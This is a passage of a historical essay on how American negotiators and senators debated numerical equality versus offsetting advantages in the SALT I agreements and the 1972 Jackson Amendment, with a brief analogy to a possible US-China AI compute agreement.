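# Equal numbers or offsetting advantages: how rivals define parity, from the 1972 Jackson Amendment to AI

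## What SALT I counted and what it left out

Rivals have parity when both accept that they are equal, by whatever measure they choose. Two governments that limit their forces can agree to the same maximum number of some counted item, which is numerical equality. Or they can accept unequal holdings because they judge that one side's lead in one thing makes up for the other's lead in another, an arrangement known as offsetting asymmetries. American politicians and negotiators argued over this choice from 1972 until the New START treaty of 2010, and anyone who wants the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence by agreement will have to make it again.

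The argument started with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, which the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. President Richard Nixon and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev concluded the first round, SALT I, by signing two documents in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set equal limits on defences, allowing each country 200 launchers for interceptor missiles, a hundred at each of two sites, according to the Department of State's submission to Nixon (1972). The Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles and gave the Soviet Union a higher limit than the United States.

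### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in an underground silo. Under the agreed definition, printed with the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), its range must exceed the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose but is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers were the remaining way to carry a nuclear weapon from one country to the other.

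SALT I mainly counted launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. The office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recorded in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) for the Moscow summit that Soviet negotiators would not accept inspection on their own soil. Each side therefore had to check the other from a distance, chiefly by satellite. Launchers were practical to count because satellite photographs show silos, though they don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

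That number was changing fast. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The United States was fitting them to its Minuteman III ICBM, which carried three, and to its Poseidon SLBM, which carried ten or more. In March 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that he still had no conclusive evidence that the Soviet Union had an operational MIRV (Seik, 1973, *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*).

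Soviet missiles were mostly bigger, though, and so had more throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry towards its target. Throw-weight limits the number and size of the warheads a missile can take. Extracts from Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's report of March 1974, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the Soviet ICBM force's throw-weight at 6 to 7 million pounds. Schlesinger expected this to reach 10 to 12 million if the Soviet Union deployed the missiles it then had in development, enough with MIRVs for roughly 7,000 warheads of one to two megatons each. Throw-weight is therefore partly a measure of how many warheads a country could add later, since one with heavy missiles and few warheads has room for more.

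Forward-based systems were American nuclear-capable aircraft stationed close enough to strike the Soviet Union, many of them in Europe. Washington saw them as part of its commitment to its allies, but Moscow considered any bomb that could land on Soviet territory a strategic weapon, wherever the aircraft took off.

### The terms, step by step

Article I barred both sides from starting construction of fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It gives no number, so the totals depend on the source. The Department of State reported 1,054 American launchers in service and none under construction, and estimated the Soviet total at about 1,618. Richardson (1973), then defense secretary, told Congress in *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1974* that 1,527 Soviet launchers were operational and another 91 silos were still under construction, which adds up to 1,618. The freeze let the Soviet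 Union finish those 91 silos.

Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The Soviet SS-9 was the only missile in that heavy category, with 313 silos, including new ones, according to Moorer's figures in Seik. The United States had no modern heavy ICBMs and could not acquire any under the agreement.

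The two delegations agreed that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent during modernisation, but they never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. On the day of signature, Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, declared that his government would consider any ICBM heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light ICBM then in service. The Soviet side had declined to adopt this definition. By 1974, according to Schlesinger's report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Soviet Union had two successors to its ordinary light missile, with three to five times the throw-weight.

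For submarines, the negotiators did write down numbers, in a Protocol attached to the agreement. The United States had 656 missile tubes and could go up to 710, on no more than 44 modern submarines. The Soviet Union had a baseline of 740 tubes, including those under construction, and could go up to 950, on no more than 62 modern submarines. Even the baseline was open to dispute. Moorer testified that American intelligence counted 42 modern Soviet submarines in service or under construction in mid-1972, while the Soviet government claimed 48, saying that workers were building major sections of the other six elsewhere.

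Each side could add submarine tubes above its baseline only by replacing older launchers, which allowed launchers to move from land to sea without raising the total. Each new tube had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. Dismantling of the old launcher had to begin no later than the start of sea trials for the replacement submarine, so in the Department of State's example, the 741st Soviet tube would require the first dismantling.

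The United States could give up 54 old Titan silos and end with 1,000 ICBMs and 710 SLBMs, which is 1,710 launchers before and after. The Soviet Union had 209 old silos to trade. Its total was 2,358 at the baseline, or 2,359 if one adds up the ceilings that Moorer gave for the end of the process. (Other accounts differ by a little; the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* has 2,348.)

The United States had little prospect of using its half of this bargain. The agreement ran for five years from 3 October 1972, and Moorer did not expect the first new American missile submarine before late 1978. The Soviet Union was already launching new missile submarines, and he thought it could reach 950 missile tubes before the agreement expired.

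The interim agreement was deliberately short-lived. Both governments agreed to keep negotiating a fuller one, and under Article VII the interim terms were not to prejudice those of the later agreement. Either government could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Congress approved the interim agreement on 30 September 1972, after the Senate had attached Senator Henry Jackson's demand for equality in the next one.

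### What stayed outside

The agreement set no limit on warheads. The Department of State noted that the United States could keep converting silos for Minuteman III and submarine tubes for Poseidon. Kissinger's office expected Minuteman III to take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding a silo. The office also recorded that the two sides had discussed limiting MIRVs but failed to agree, because the Americans wanted to restrict testing and deployment while the Soviets wanted to restrict production and deployment.

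The pages of testimony in Seik allow an estimate of warheads, though they contain no official total. Moorer listed 230 Minuteman IIIs and 320 Poseidons, some still in conversion, among the 1,710 American missiles. The American force could strike about 5,050 separate targets, assuming three warheads for each Minuteman III, ten for each Poseidon and one target for each remaining missile. The Soviet force had no MIRVs, so it could strike at most one target per launcher, or 2,358 if the Soviet Union deployed every launcher the agreement allowed.

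According to notes from Kissinger's office, SALT I left out bombers of every kind because the two sides disagreed over whether to count forward-based aircraft in Europe. The Soviet negotiators wanted to include everything that could deliver a nuclear weapon onto Soviet territory, including those aircraft, but not their own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. The American side refused to treat the forward-based aircraft as strategic. The same notes list about 450 American B-52s and about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Richardson counted about 195 Soviet aircraft, but some 50 were tankers and several more flew reconnaissance, so fewer than 150 could drop a bomb.

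Britain and France also had missile submarines, and the Soviet government tried to put on record an offset for them. On 17 May 1972 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, stated that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers between them. The United States had 41 of those submarines and 656 of the launchers, which left 9 submarines with 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies built more, he claimed, the Soviet Union could too. He added that the submarine terms only partly compensated his country for an imbalance in how the two fleets could deploy, and he wanted later talks to close the American submarine bases abroad. Smith rejected this reasoning on 24 May, and both men repeated their positions on the day of signature.

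The two governments signed the same unequal numbers without agreeing why they were unequal. Semenov saw the extra Soviet tubes as compensation for allied submarines and overseas bases. The Americans accepted the tubes but denied owing any such compensation, and they defended the terms by citing other advantages. The text contains no figure for how many bombers or warheads would make up for a missing launcher.

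The table lists both the counted and uncounted items. Its figure for separately aimed warheads is the estimate above, and its entry for allied submarines comes from Semenov's statement.

| Item | United States | Soviet Union | Larger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counted** | | | | |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 | Soviet Union | Department of State |
| SLBM launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 | Soviet Union | Federation of American Scientists |
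| All launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 | Soviet Union | Seik |
| SLBM launchers after replacement | 710 | 950 | Soviet Union | Federation of American Scientists |
| Modern heavy ICBM launchers | 0 | 313 | Soviet Union | Seik |
| **Not counted** | | | | |
| Heavy bombers | about 450 | about 190 | United States | Kissinger's office |
| Separately aimed missile warheads | about 5,050 | at most 2,358 | United States | estimate from Seik |
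| ICBM throw-weight | smaller | 6–7 million pounds (1974) | Soviet Union | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Forward-based aircraft | no agreed count | none in range of the US | United States | Kissinger's office |
| Allied missile submarines | 9, with 144 tubes | none | United States | Federation of American Scientists |

The total for all missile launchers put the United States 648 behind the Soviet Union. Including heavy bombers reduced the gap to about 390. Including allied submarine tubes as well, as Semenov wanted, reduced it to under 250, even before forward-based aircraft were counted. In separately aimed warheads, the United States led by more than two to one. All of these counts are correct, and the dispute was mostly about which one to use.

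The choice of unit could change which side appeared ahead in explosive power. Moorer told the Senate that the Soviet Union far surpassed the United States in total megatons. Ten months earlier, Kissinger's office had claimed American superiority in equivalent megatons. This measure raises each warhead's yield to the power of two-thirds, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the yield. One eight-megaton warhead counts as four equivalent megatons, while eight one-megaton warheads count as eight. The measure therefore favors a force of many small warheads over one with a few huge ones.

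The two countries had different needs as well as different weapons. The United States had promised to defend allies across two oceans, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours. The State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* gives this as one reason the negotiators found overall equivalence so hard to define. The obvious solution was to set the same total for both countries, and by November 1974 the White House was doing so. In a briefing that month, whose transcript is at the Ford Library Museum, it promised "equal numbers on both sides" and no compensation for forward-based systems.

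For an AI agreement between the United States and China, the closest equivalent to a launcher is the chip, a physical object that inspectors could count. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, roughly as MIRVs did with silos, and are much harder to see from outside. Electricity limits how many chips a country can run at once. The two countries have uneven shares of all three, so a table like the one above would again show different leaders in different rows.

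## The case for equal numbers: Senator Jackson's amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, voted reliably for progressive causes at home and had little faith in détente, the policy of easing relations with the Soviet Union. He made no serious attempt to defeat SALT I. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that Jackson knew the accords would pass and set out to shape the next round of talks instead. The State Department had recommended that both houses approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution because the agreement was narrow and temporary. This gave Jackson an opening, since anything Congress adds to a joint resolution becomes law when the president signs it.

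### The text

In the one operative request of Jackson's amendment, Congress "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" that, among other things, "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. This wording, from the Congressional Record (1972) for 14 September, became part of Public Law 92-448.

The request is limited in three ways. Its wording, "urges and requests," is advisory. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and thought missile totals beyond a certain minimum had little bearing on deterrence, told the Senate that the President would do as he pleased. The request also applies only to a "future treaty," so it left the Interim Agreement's unequal numbers in place. Finally, it concerns ceilings, so the United States could accept an equal ceiling and then build fewer weapons than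 the limit allowed. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who supported Jackson, understood it this way and thought the country needed the right to match the Soviet Union, whether or not it used that right.

A treaty that gave the United States the higher ceiling would also satisfy the request. Congress did not define equality. The closest it came was recognising the principle of equality in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which set matching limits on defences. Congress also did not define "intercontinental strategic forces". Jackson meant ICBMs, SLBMs and long-range bombers, but Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the Air Force, pointed out that on a strict reading the phrase might cover only land-based missiles.

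Congress placed its request for equal ceilings between two other statements. In one, it backed the existing American position that if five years passed without a fuller agreement, and the survival of American deterrent forces came under threat as a result, this could jeopardise the country's supreme interests, which was the agreed ground for withdrawal. In the other, it tied the success of arms control to "a vigorous research and development and modernization program", so it was asking for a continuing technological race under the equal ceilings.

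### How it passed

Jackson's first draft was tougher than the final text. Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa still seemed to be attacking that draft on 14 September, when he complained that senators were about to declare improved Soviet weapons contrary to the supreme national interest, and so a reason to abandon both accords. He found this odd because the Senate had just approved money for the new Trident missile submarine. In the final text, the danger to the national interest comes from failed negotiations, not from improved Soviet weapons. The American delegation had already given a formal warning in almost the same words on 9 May, as William Van Cleave (1972) reminded the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*. On that point, the final text committed Congress only to what the administration had already said.

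The White House endorsed the amendment but not Jackson's explanation that it left American nuclear forces in Europe out of the calculation of equality. Ronald Ziegler, Nixon's press secretary, announced on 9 August that the administration would leave that question to the negotiators. Senator John Pastore of Rhode Island, who supported the amendment, thought officials knew they had "picked up the short end of the stick" in Moscow and wanted to correct this without admitting it. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who opposed it, attributed the administration's mixed signals to Nixon's need to sell the agreement to the right wing of his own party.

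By mid-September Jackson had 43 co-sponsors, including Hugh Scott, the Senate Republican leader. On September 14 the Senate voted 76 to 15 to limit debate, and Jackson's opponents then tried three times to change the standard.

| Proposed by | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Replace the whole text with support for talks based on "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" | Defeated, 38–48 |
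| Symington | Delete "intercontinental", so that forward-based aircraft would count | Defeated, 38–51 |
| Muskie | Replace the request with "overall equality" in nuclear strength and a sufficient American defence | Defeated, 35–55 |
| Javits and Mathias | Remove an implication that the United States lacked a prudent strategic posture | Jackson accepted |
| Cranston and Taft | Limit the call for modernisation to "present world conditions" | Jackson accepted |

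These votes help show what the majority meant. By rejecting Fulbright's and Muskie's proposals, senators twice declined to make offsetting asymmetries the stated goal. They also kept forward-based aircraft out of the count by rejecting Symington's. But none of the three votes settled which feature of an intercontinental missile the United States should match.

Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* records the vote on the amendment as 56 to 35. The Senate passed the whole resolution the same day by 88 to 2. The House had already approved the agreement without conditions, and on 25 September it accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4. Nixon signed it five days later. Most of the 35 senators who opposed Jackson's standard then voted for the resolution that contained it, so the lopsided final votes are a poor measure of support for equal numbers.

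The law also contained a different idea of equality from Jackson's. In its opening paragraphs, the U.S. Congress (1972) endorsed parts of a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow on 29 May. The two leaders had based peaceful relations on each other's security interests and "the principle of equality", and had renounced attempts to gain a unilateral advantage. These passages contain no numbers, so anyone who preferred a general balance to matching totals could also find support in the statute.

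### Why a technical lead is a poor substitute

Defenders of SALT I treated the American lead in MIRVs as compensation for having fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. Jackson's main argument was that a permanent treaty based on the same bargain would guarantee the Soviet advantage by fixing the number of launchers. The American advantage, which he called "ephemeral", would run out because the treaty would not stop technology from changing.

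Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and its rival has 1,500 missiles with one each. The first country leads by 3,000 warheads to 1,500. If the rival then learns to fit three warheads on each missile, the rival leads by 4,500 to 3,000. The first country can't build more launchers because it has agreed not to. It can only try to put more warheads on each missile, but its missiles may be too small to carry them.

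The United States faced that last problem. Senator Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, one of Jackson's co-sponsors, put the Soviet lead in throw-weight at four or five to one and expected the Soviet Union to be able to deploy multiple warheads within five years. The administration's own defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had testified that American technology was 18 to 24 months ahead, which was less than half the life of the Interim Agreement.

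A lead in technology differs from a lead in deployed weapons, though. Symington cited a recent administration projection that the United States would have 10,000 warheads in 1977 and the Soviet Union about 4,000, so officials expected the American advantage in warheads to outlast the Interim Agreement. Jackson's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent treaty, which his amendment addressed, than against the temporary agreement before the Senate. Schlesinger's 1974 forecast of about 7,000 Soviet warheads suggests that Jackson was right about the trend.

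Jackson also objected that nobody could write the American lead into a treaty. The United States could not verify Soviet warhead numbers, accuracy or reliability. Muskie had proposed to take account of "survivability" and "technical reliability", and Jackson asked how anyone would negotiate a freeze on such things. A country that accepts fewer launchers because its missiles are better is bound by a written limit on its launchers, but it can only estimate how the other side's missiles compare.

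Jackson thought forward-based aircraft were just as perishable, for political reasons. The United States had recently had bases in France, Libya and Okinawa, and its position in Iceland was now in doubt. A treaty that left it with fewer weapons at home because it had aircraft abroad could become dangerous if a host government closed the base. Those aircraft also defended allies who had no seat at SALT, and he wanted to discuss them in a wider negotiation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. He claimed that only "perhaps a few tens" of the aircraft in Europe could survive a Soviet strike and then reach Soviet territory.

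Symington didn't believe it. He had visited a base where each aircraft had its own target town, and he was certain that Moscow would never sign a treaty that ignored such a force. His objection was reasonable, and senators who knew the subject well agreed with him, but he was wrong. The equal totals of November 1974 left such aircraft out.

### What a signature adds

The administration also argued, more modestly, that because the Soviet Union already had more launchers, the agreement only recognised the imbalance and stopped it from getting worse. Van Cleave, a professor at the University of Southern California who had advised the American delegation, testified on 25 July that formal consent by Congress would go well beyond recognising the imbalance. The United States would be "giving it our stamp of approval". A country that signs such an agreement also promises not to catch up during its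 term.

The signed numbers also become the starting point for the next negotiation. Van Cleave asked why the Soviet Union should give up in SALT II what it had gained, or refused to give up, in SALT I. His account of the talks shows how quickly the starting point had already moved:

| Date | Soviet launchers | American position, on Van Cleave's account |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | About as many ICBMs as the United States, and the first modern missile submarines | Preserve the existing balance, with a small American lead |
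| August 1970 | Not given | Equal ceilings, according to press reports |
| May 1971 | About 1,450 ICBMs and 400 SLBMs, including those under construction | Freeze both sides at existing levels, according to press reports |
| May 1972 | Over 1,600 ICBMs and 740 SLBMs, with up to 950 SLBMs by replacement | Sign the Interim Agreement |

Whether this was a bad bargain depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without it. The administration predicted 1,000 more ICBMs and a fleet of over 90 modern missile submarines within five years. Van Cleave compared that prediction with what the Defense Department had reported before it had an agreement to defend. According to those reports, Soviet silo construction was ending. Submarine construction was continuing, but at eight boats a year the published figures implied a fleet of 66 to 69 by 1977, compared with the 62 the agreement allowed. If he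 was right, the United States had accepted unequal limits that prevented very little Soviet construction.

He was a declared opponent of the agreement, and Jackson, who chaired most of the session, asked him friendly questions. His estimate also assumes that shipyards would build at a steady rate. Still, he based it on the administration's published figures and admitted that American forecasts of Soviet forces had often been wrong. Those forecasts had usually been too low, which weakens his case because it makes the larger forecast of 1972 harder to dismiss.

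### Who looks at the totals

Van Cleave testified that many other governments would see the launcher count as American acceptance of relative weakness for the rest of the decade and would adjust their foreign policies accordingly. He could cite Laird, who had told Congress in February 1972 that having substantially fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union could have "a tremendous effect" on American foreign policy and national will. Three months later Nixon signed an agreement that allowed the United States 44 missile submarines and the Soviet Union 62.

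The argument works only for figures that a legislator or voter can compare without expert help. Anyone can see that 1,710 launchers are fewer than 2,358, but very few people could say how the two forces compare in equivalent megatons, or whether that comparison should reassure them. On this view, an offset may be militarily sound and still fail politically, because the people who must be convinced notice the shortfall in launchers but can't judge the advantage that is meant to make up for it.

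Neither Laird nor Van Cleave named a government that had changed its policy because of a launcher count, so their claim was a prediction. Two senators did offer some evidence that equal standing mattered to the Soviets. Frank Church of Idaho, who had taken part in an interview with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in July 1971, recalled that Kosygin repeatedly returned to the principle of equality. Alan Cranston of California, who had been in the Soviet Union the week before the debate, said its people and leaders were proud of agreements that recognised their new equal status.

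But both men opposed Jackson and used these reports against him. The Soviet leaders evidently felt equal under terms that gave them more launchers and the United States more warheads and bombers. Church compared Jackson's standard to a gold scale on which the United States would place only some of its weapons. If equality depends on what each side can accept, Soviet leaders may see a total as rigged even when American leaders consider it fair.

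### A rule that negotiators cannot bend

Fulbright had offered three words, "equality, parity, and sufficiency", and Jackson complained that they were "hardly synonymous". Muskie had drafted a longer alternative that listed delivery vehicles, warheads, accuracy, throw-weight, megatonnage, reliability, geography, deployment and survivability, among other things. Under Muskie's draft, inequality in any of these would be acceptable as long as the overall balance held.

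The list has no exchange rate, meaning the amount of one asset that makes up for a given amount of another, such as the number of warheads that equal a submarine. Unless negotiators agree on a rate beforehand, they can describe almost any package as balanced, and they are also the people best placed to judge that claim. With equal totals, a senator only needs to compare two figures.

Jackson had a specific example of what he feared. In October 1970 Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, told him that the American proposal would let the United States deploy up to 250 large missiles of any kind. The Interim Agreement allowed the United States no heavy missiles and the Soviet Union 313. A standing instruction to refuse unequal limits would have ruled out that difference. Van Cleave described a "constant erosion" of American positions, although he allowed that concessions can also be an honest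 search for terms both sides will accept.

Jackson also had a precedent in the ABM Treaty, which gave both countries the same limits on sites, interceptors and radars, at Soviet insistence by his account. This was a fair point, since Soviet negotiators could hardly call the principle unreasonable. But equal limits were easier to agree on for defences, because neither country had yet built many.

A rule this firm can also prevent any agreement. Muskie claimed that there would have been no SALT I if Jackson's standard had governed it. Jackson's own witness, Van Cleave, came close to conceding this when he testified that the Soviet Union had not been interested in equal levels at any time since the talks began. Van Cleave found this tolerable because he preferred no agreement to the one on offer, but it was a serious drawback for a senator who wanted the Soviet build-up to stop.

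The two sides also disagreed about where equal numbers would lead. Jackson saw a "golden opportunity" for the Soviet Union to stop building submarines short of 62 and to dismantle old ICBMs, so that the two would be equal at the American level. Muskie expected both countries to build until they matched in every kind of weapon. The amendment is compatible with either outcome, because Congress asked for American limits no lower than the Soviet ones but did not specify a level.

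### Launchers or throw-weight?

A simple rule requires agreement on what to count, and Jackson was inconsistent about this. The table lists statements of his that Krepon collected from the six weeks of debate, and the last row adds two from the day of the vote.

| Date in 1972 | What Jackson wanted to be equal | Throw-weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Land-based ICBMs and sea-based missiles | Not mentioned | Arms Control Wonk |
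| 11 August | Launchers | Taken into account | Arms Control Wonk |
| 14 August | Launchers | Taken into account | Arms Control Wonk |
| 7 September | ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers | Not mentioned | Arms Control Wonk |
| 14 September | Intercontinental forces, with freedom to mix | "Size or throw-weight" taken into account | Congressional Record |

Some of this variation is minor. When Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey asked Jackson whether he wanted equality in every weapon, Jackson replied that both sides should keep their freedom to mix, the right to choose which weapons made up their total. This suggests he wanted an equal aggregate, with one ceiling on missiles and bombers combined. Counting bombers also made his demand easier to meet because it narrowed the Soviet lead.

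Throw-weight makes a much bigger difference. Suppose each country has 2,000 missiles and the Soviet force has four times the total throw-weight, the lower of Hansen's two ratios. The two countries are already equal in launchers, but to equalize throw-weight the Soviet Union would have to cut its force to 500 missiles of the same type or replace it with lighter ones. That cut of 1,500 missiles is larger than the launcher gap that started the dispute.

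Jackson never settled what "taking account of" throw-weight would involve. Negotiators could set a second ceiling, the same for both countries, on total throw-weight, which would still be numerical equality. Or they could adjust the launcher total so that a heavy missile counted for more than a light one, which would require an exchange rate between launchers and payload. Jackson did not supply one, even though the lack of an exchange rate was a good reason to reject Muskie's list.

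The adjusted total would also have been an odd position for Jackson to take, because it would count throw-weight, in which the Soviet Union led, but not accuracy or warhead numbers, in which the United States led. Jackson did have a principled reason to treat throw-weight differently, since it determines how far a force can grow. But he had dismissed accuracy and reliability because the United States could not verify them, and in his speeches against the three hostile amendments he offered no way to verify throw-weight.

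The text fits plain totals better. It never mentions throw-weight, although Jackson had been using the term on the Senate floor for a month. Congress compared the limits that a treaty provides for each country, so if the treaty limits only missiles and bombers, equal totals of missiles and bombers satisfy the request. Jackson told the Senate that his language rested on "the simple principle of numerical equality" in the ABM Treaty.

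However, the amendment uses the word "forces", which is broader than "launchers", and by Jackson's account the ABM Treaty matched radars in size as well as number. A future president could therefore pursue equal throw-weight under the amendment, but it does not require him to.

Jackson's supporters also understood the amendment differently. John Stennis of Mississippi, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee and a co-sponsor, thought the main aim was to balance launchers, warheads, destructive power and potential growth, a list close to Muskie's. The White House, another supporter, had publicly rejected Jackson's view of the forces in Europe. Krepon calls the measure a "motherhood and apple pie amendment", and a more exact clause would probably have lost some of these supporters.

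In Krepon's view, the amendment was meant to strengthen the American position in the next negotiation and to give Jackson grounds for criticising the result. The lack of a definition helped with the second purpose. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two governments agreed on equal totals of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Those totals satisfied the amendment's wording, but Jackson still judged that the resulting treaty, SALT II, fell well short of his standard.

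## The case for offsetting advantages: the defence of SALT I

Jackson's first complaint about SALT I reached Nixon's delegation before it left Moscow. He said the agreement held the United States to a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload while leaving the Soviet Union free to multiply its warheads. Kissinger sent his deputy, Alexander Haig, seven points to use in reply (*Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Kissinger called the payload charge "absurd", arguing that the Soviet advantage would have grown further without an agreement.

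Officials defended the unequal launcher totals that summer by arguing that American leads in other areas made up for the difference, which is an argument about parity. They also argued that the United States would have had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union with or without an agreement. That may be a good reason to sign, but it has no bearing on parity, because it would justify any limits that were better than none.

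### The American leads

A press article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) listed the American advantages that officials cited: multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and generally better technology. In its notes for the Moscow summit, Kissinger's office claimed that American missile submarines were quieter than Soviet ones, spent more time on station and carried longer-range missiles. The Air Force planned to equip about 280 of its B-52s to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each, which crews could fire without flying over the target. Fully loaded, these bombers would carry 5,600 missiles, none of which SALT I counted.

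Barnaby, Haagerup and colleagues (1972), in *European Security, SALT and U.S.-European Relations*, estimated that the Soviet Union might need three submarines for every two American ones to keep equal numbers on station, because American crews could use bases in Scotland and Spain while Soviet crews had a longer journey. At that ratio, the 62 modern submarines that the agreement allowed the Soviet Union were equivalent to about 41 American ones, which is the number the United States had. The match may be a coincidence, since the American delegation denied owing any compensation for its bases. But a senator who compared only the totals would have missed that, by this estimate, the two fleets could keep about the same number of submarines within range.

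The launcher gap was also partly an American choice. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, the Defense Department's representative on the SALT delegation, reminded Nixon in November 1969 that when the previous administration stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, it already planned to fit them with MIRVs. It had put its money into warheads instead of silos, so counting only silos would leave out what it had bought.

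Soviet negotiators also seem to have taken the American warhead lead seriously. Kissinger's office recorded that they rejected cuts to a common number of launchers, "particularly in the light of our warhead superiority". Both sides had to accept an offset, and equal launcher totals in 1972 would have looked to Moscow like a demand to give up its lead in launchers while the Americans kept their lead in warheads.

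### What would have happened anyway

Kissinger argued that a five-year freeze would stop Soviet construction but nothing the Americans had planned, because the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and no new missile submarine due before 1978. He wanted Haig to ask whether Jackson knew of any programme that Congress might have approved and that would have changed the missile numbers within five years.

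Nixon was blunter in private. The Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant* transcribes an Oval Office tape made shortly before Secretary of State William Rogers testified on 19 June. Nixon told Rogers that officials could not call the agreement a better deal for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because it wasn't one. On offensive weapons, he said, "we have no cards to play with". The Joint Chiefs opposed a crash submarine programme, and he thought Congress would not pay for a build-up.

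How much the freeze achieved depends on how many submarines the Soviet Union would otherwise have built by 1977, and officials did not give a consistent figure:

| Forecast | Modern Soviet submarines without an agreement | Excess over the 62 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, to Congress | over 90 | over 28 |
| Kissinger, to Haig | about 87 | about 25 |
| Kissinger's office | 80–85 | 18–23 |
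| Van Cleave, from earlier official figures | 66–69 | 4–7 |

The forecasts for land-based missiles were further apart. The administration predicted 1,000 more Soviet ICBMs, but Kissinger's office conceded in its notes that perhaps "the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". If so, the freeze on silos did not prevent a buildup, though it did commit the Soviets to a limit they already intended to keep.

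Van Cleave also objected that the comparison assumed Soviet factories would keep up their pace and the United States would do nothing in response, although Nixon had suggested that without an agreement he would spend another $15 billion a year. But Nixon had privately told Republican leaders that a $20 billion increase to catch up with the Soviet Union was "totally unrealistic". If he was right about Congress, the United States would have responded weakly, and the freeze was a better deal than Van Cleave allowed. However, this defence depends on American weakness, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that American leads already made the two forces equal.

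The Department of State avoided this difficulty in its official submission. It relied on the agreement's narrow scope and short term, and did not argue that American leads made up for the launcher gap.

On 15 June Kissinger briefed members of Congress at the White House and linked the offensive limits to the ABM Treaty. He said, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, that by limiting defences the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". A country that expects its rival to shoot down most of its missiles has to build many more to be sure that some get through. Because the treaty allowed each side no more than 200 interceptors, both could be confident of retaliating with the missiles they had.

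### Enough to retaliate

Several senators took this reasoning further than the administration did. In the Congressional Record for 3 August, Muskie argued that the ABM Treaty made war less likely because both countries had accepted that they would stay vulnerable to retaliation. Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, a former vice president, compared two published forecasts for the next five years. One had the United States clearly ahead, and the other, Admiral Moorer's, had the two arsenals almost level. Humphrey thought it hardly mattered which was right, because the United States would have enough either way. He also warned that if the United States tried to regain superiority, the Soviet Union would respond by building more itself.

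Both men were speaking about the agreements as a whole, six weeks before the vote on Jackson's amendment. Fulbright based his case against the amendment on the same idea.

Suppose the threat of 200 warheads landing on Soviet territory is enough to deter an attack, and that 2,000 American warheads would survive a Soviet first strike. If the Soviet Union adds 600 launchers that can destroy another 500 warheads, 1,500 still survive, and deterrence is as strong as before. The extra launchers matter only if they bring the number of surviving warheads close to 200. Submarines at sea make that very difficult, because an attacker has to find them before it can target them.

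This argument is hard to reconcile with the administration's. Kissinger's office treated MIRVs as the main American asset and asked Congress for strong support for new weapons. Muskie pointed out that the United States had developed MIRVs largely to get through a big Soviet missile defence, which the ABM Treaty now ruled out. He opposed a build-up and called the military procurement bill that the Senate had just taken up "bitterly disappointing". If the United States needed a lead in warheads to make up for having fewer launchers, it had to keep paying for that lead, but it didn't need one if a secure ability to retaliate was enough.

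### How the weights decide who is ahead

Judging whether one side's advantages offset the other's requires adding up unlike things. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies the number of weapons of each kind by a weight for that kind and adds the results.

Score = (launchers × launcher weight) + (bombers × bomber weight) + (any other asset × its weight)

The exchange rate between two weapons is the ratio of their weights. If a launcher has a weight of 1 and a bomber has a weight of 3, one bomber makes up for three launchers. On this account, unequal forces count as equal when their scores are about the same.

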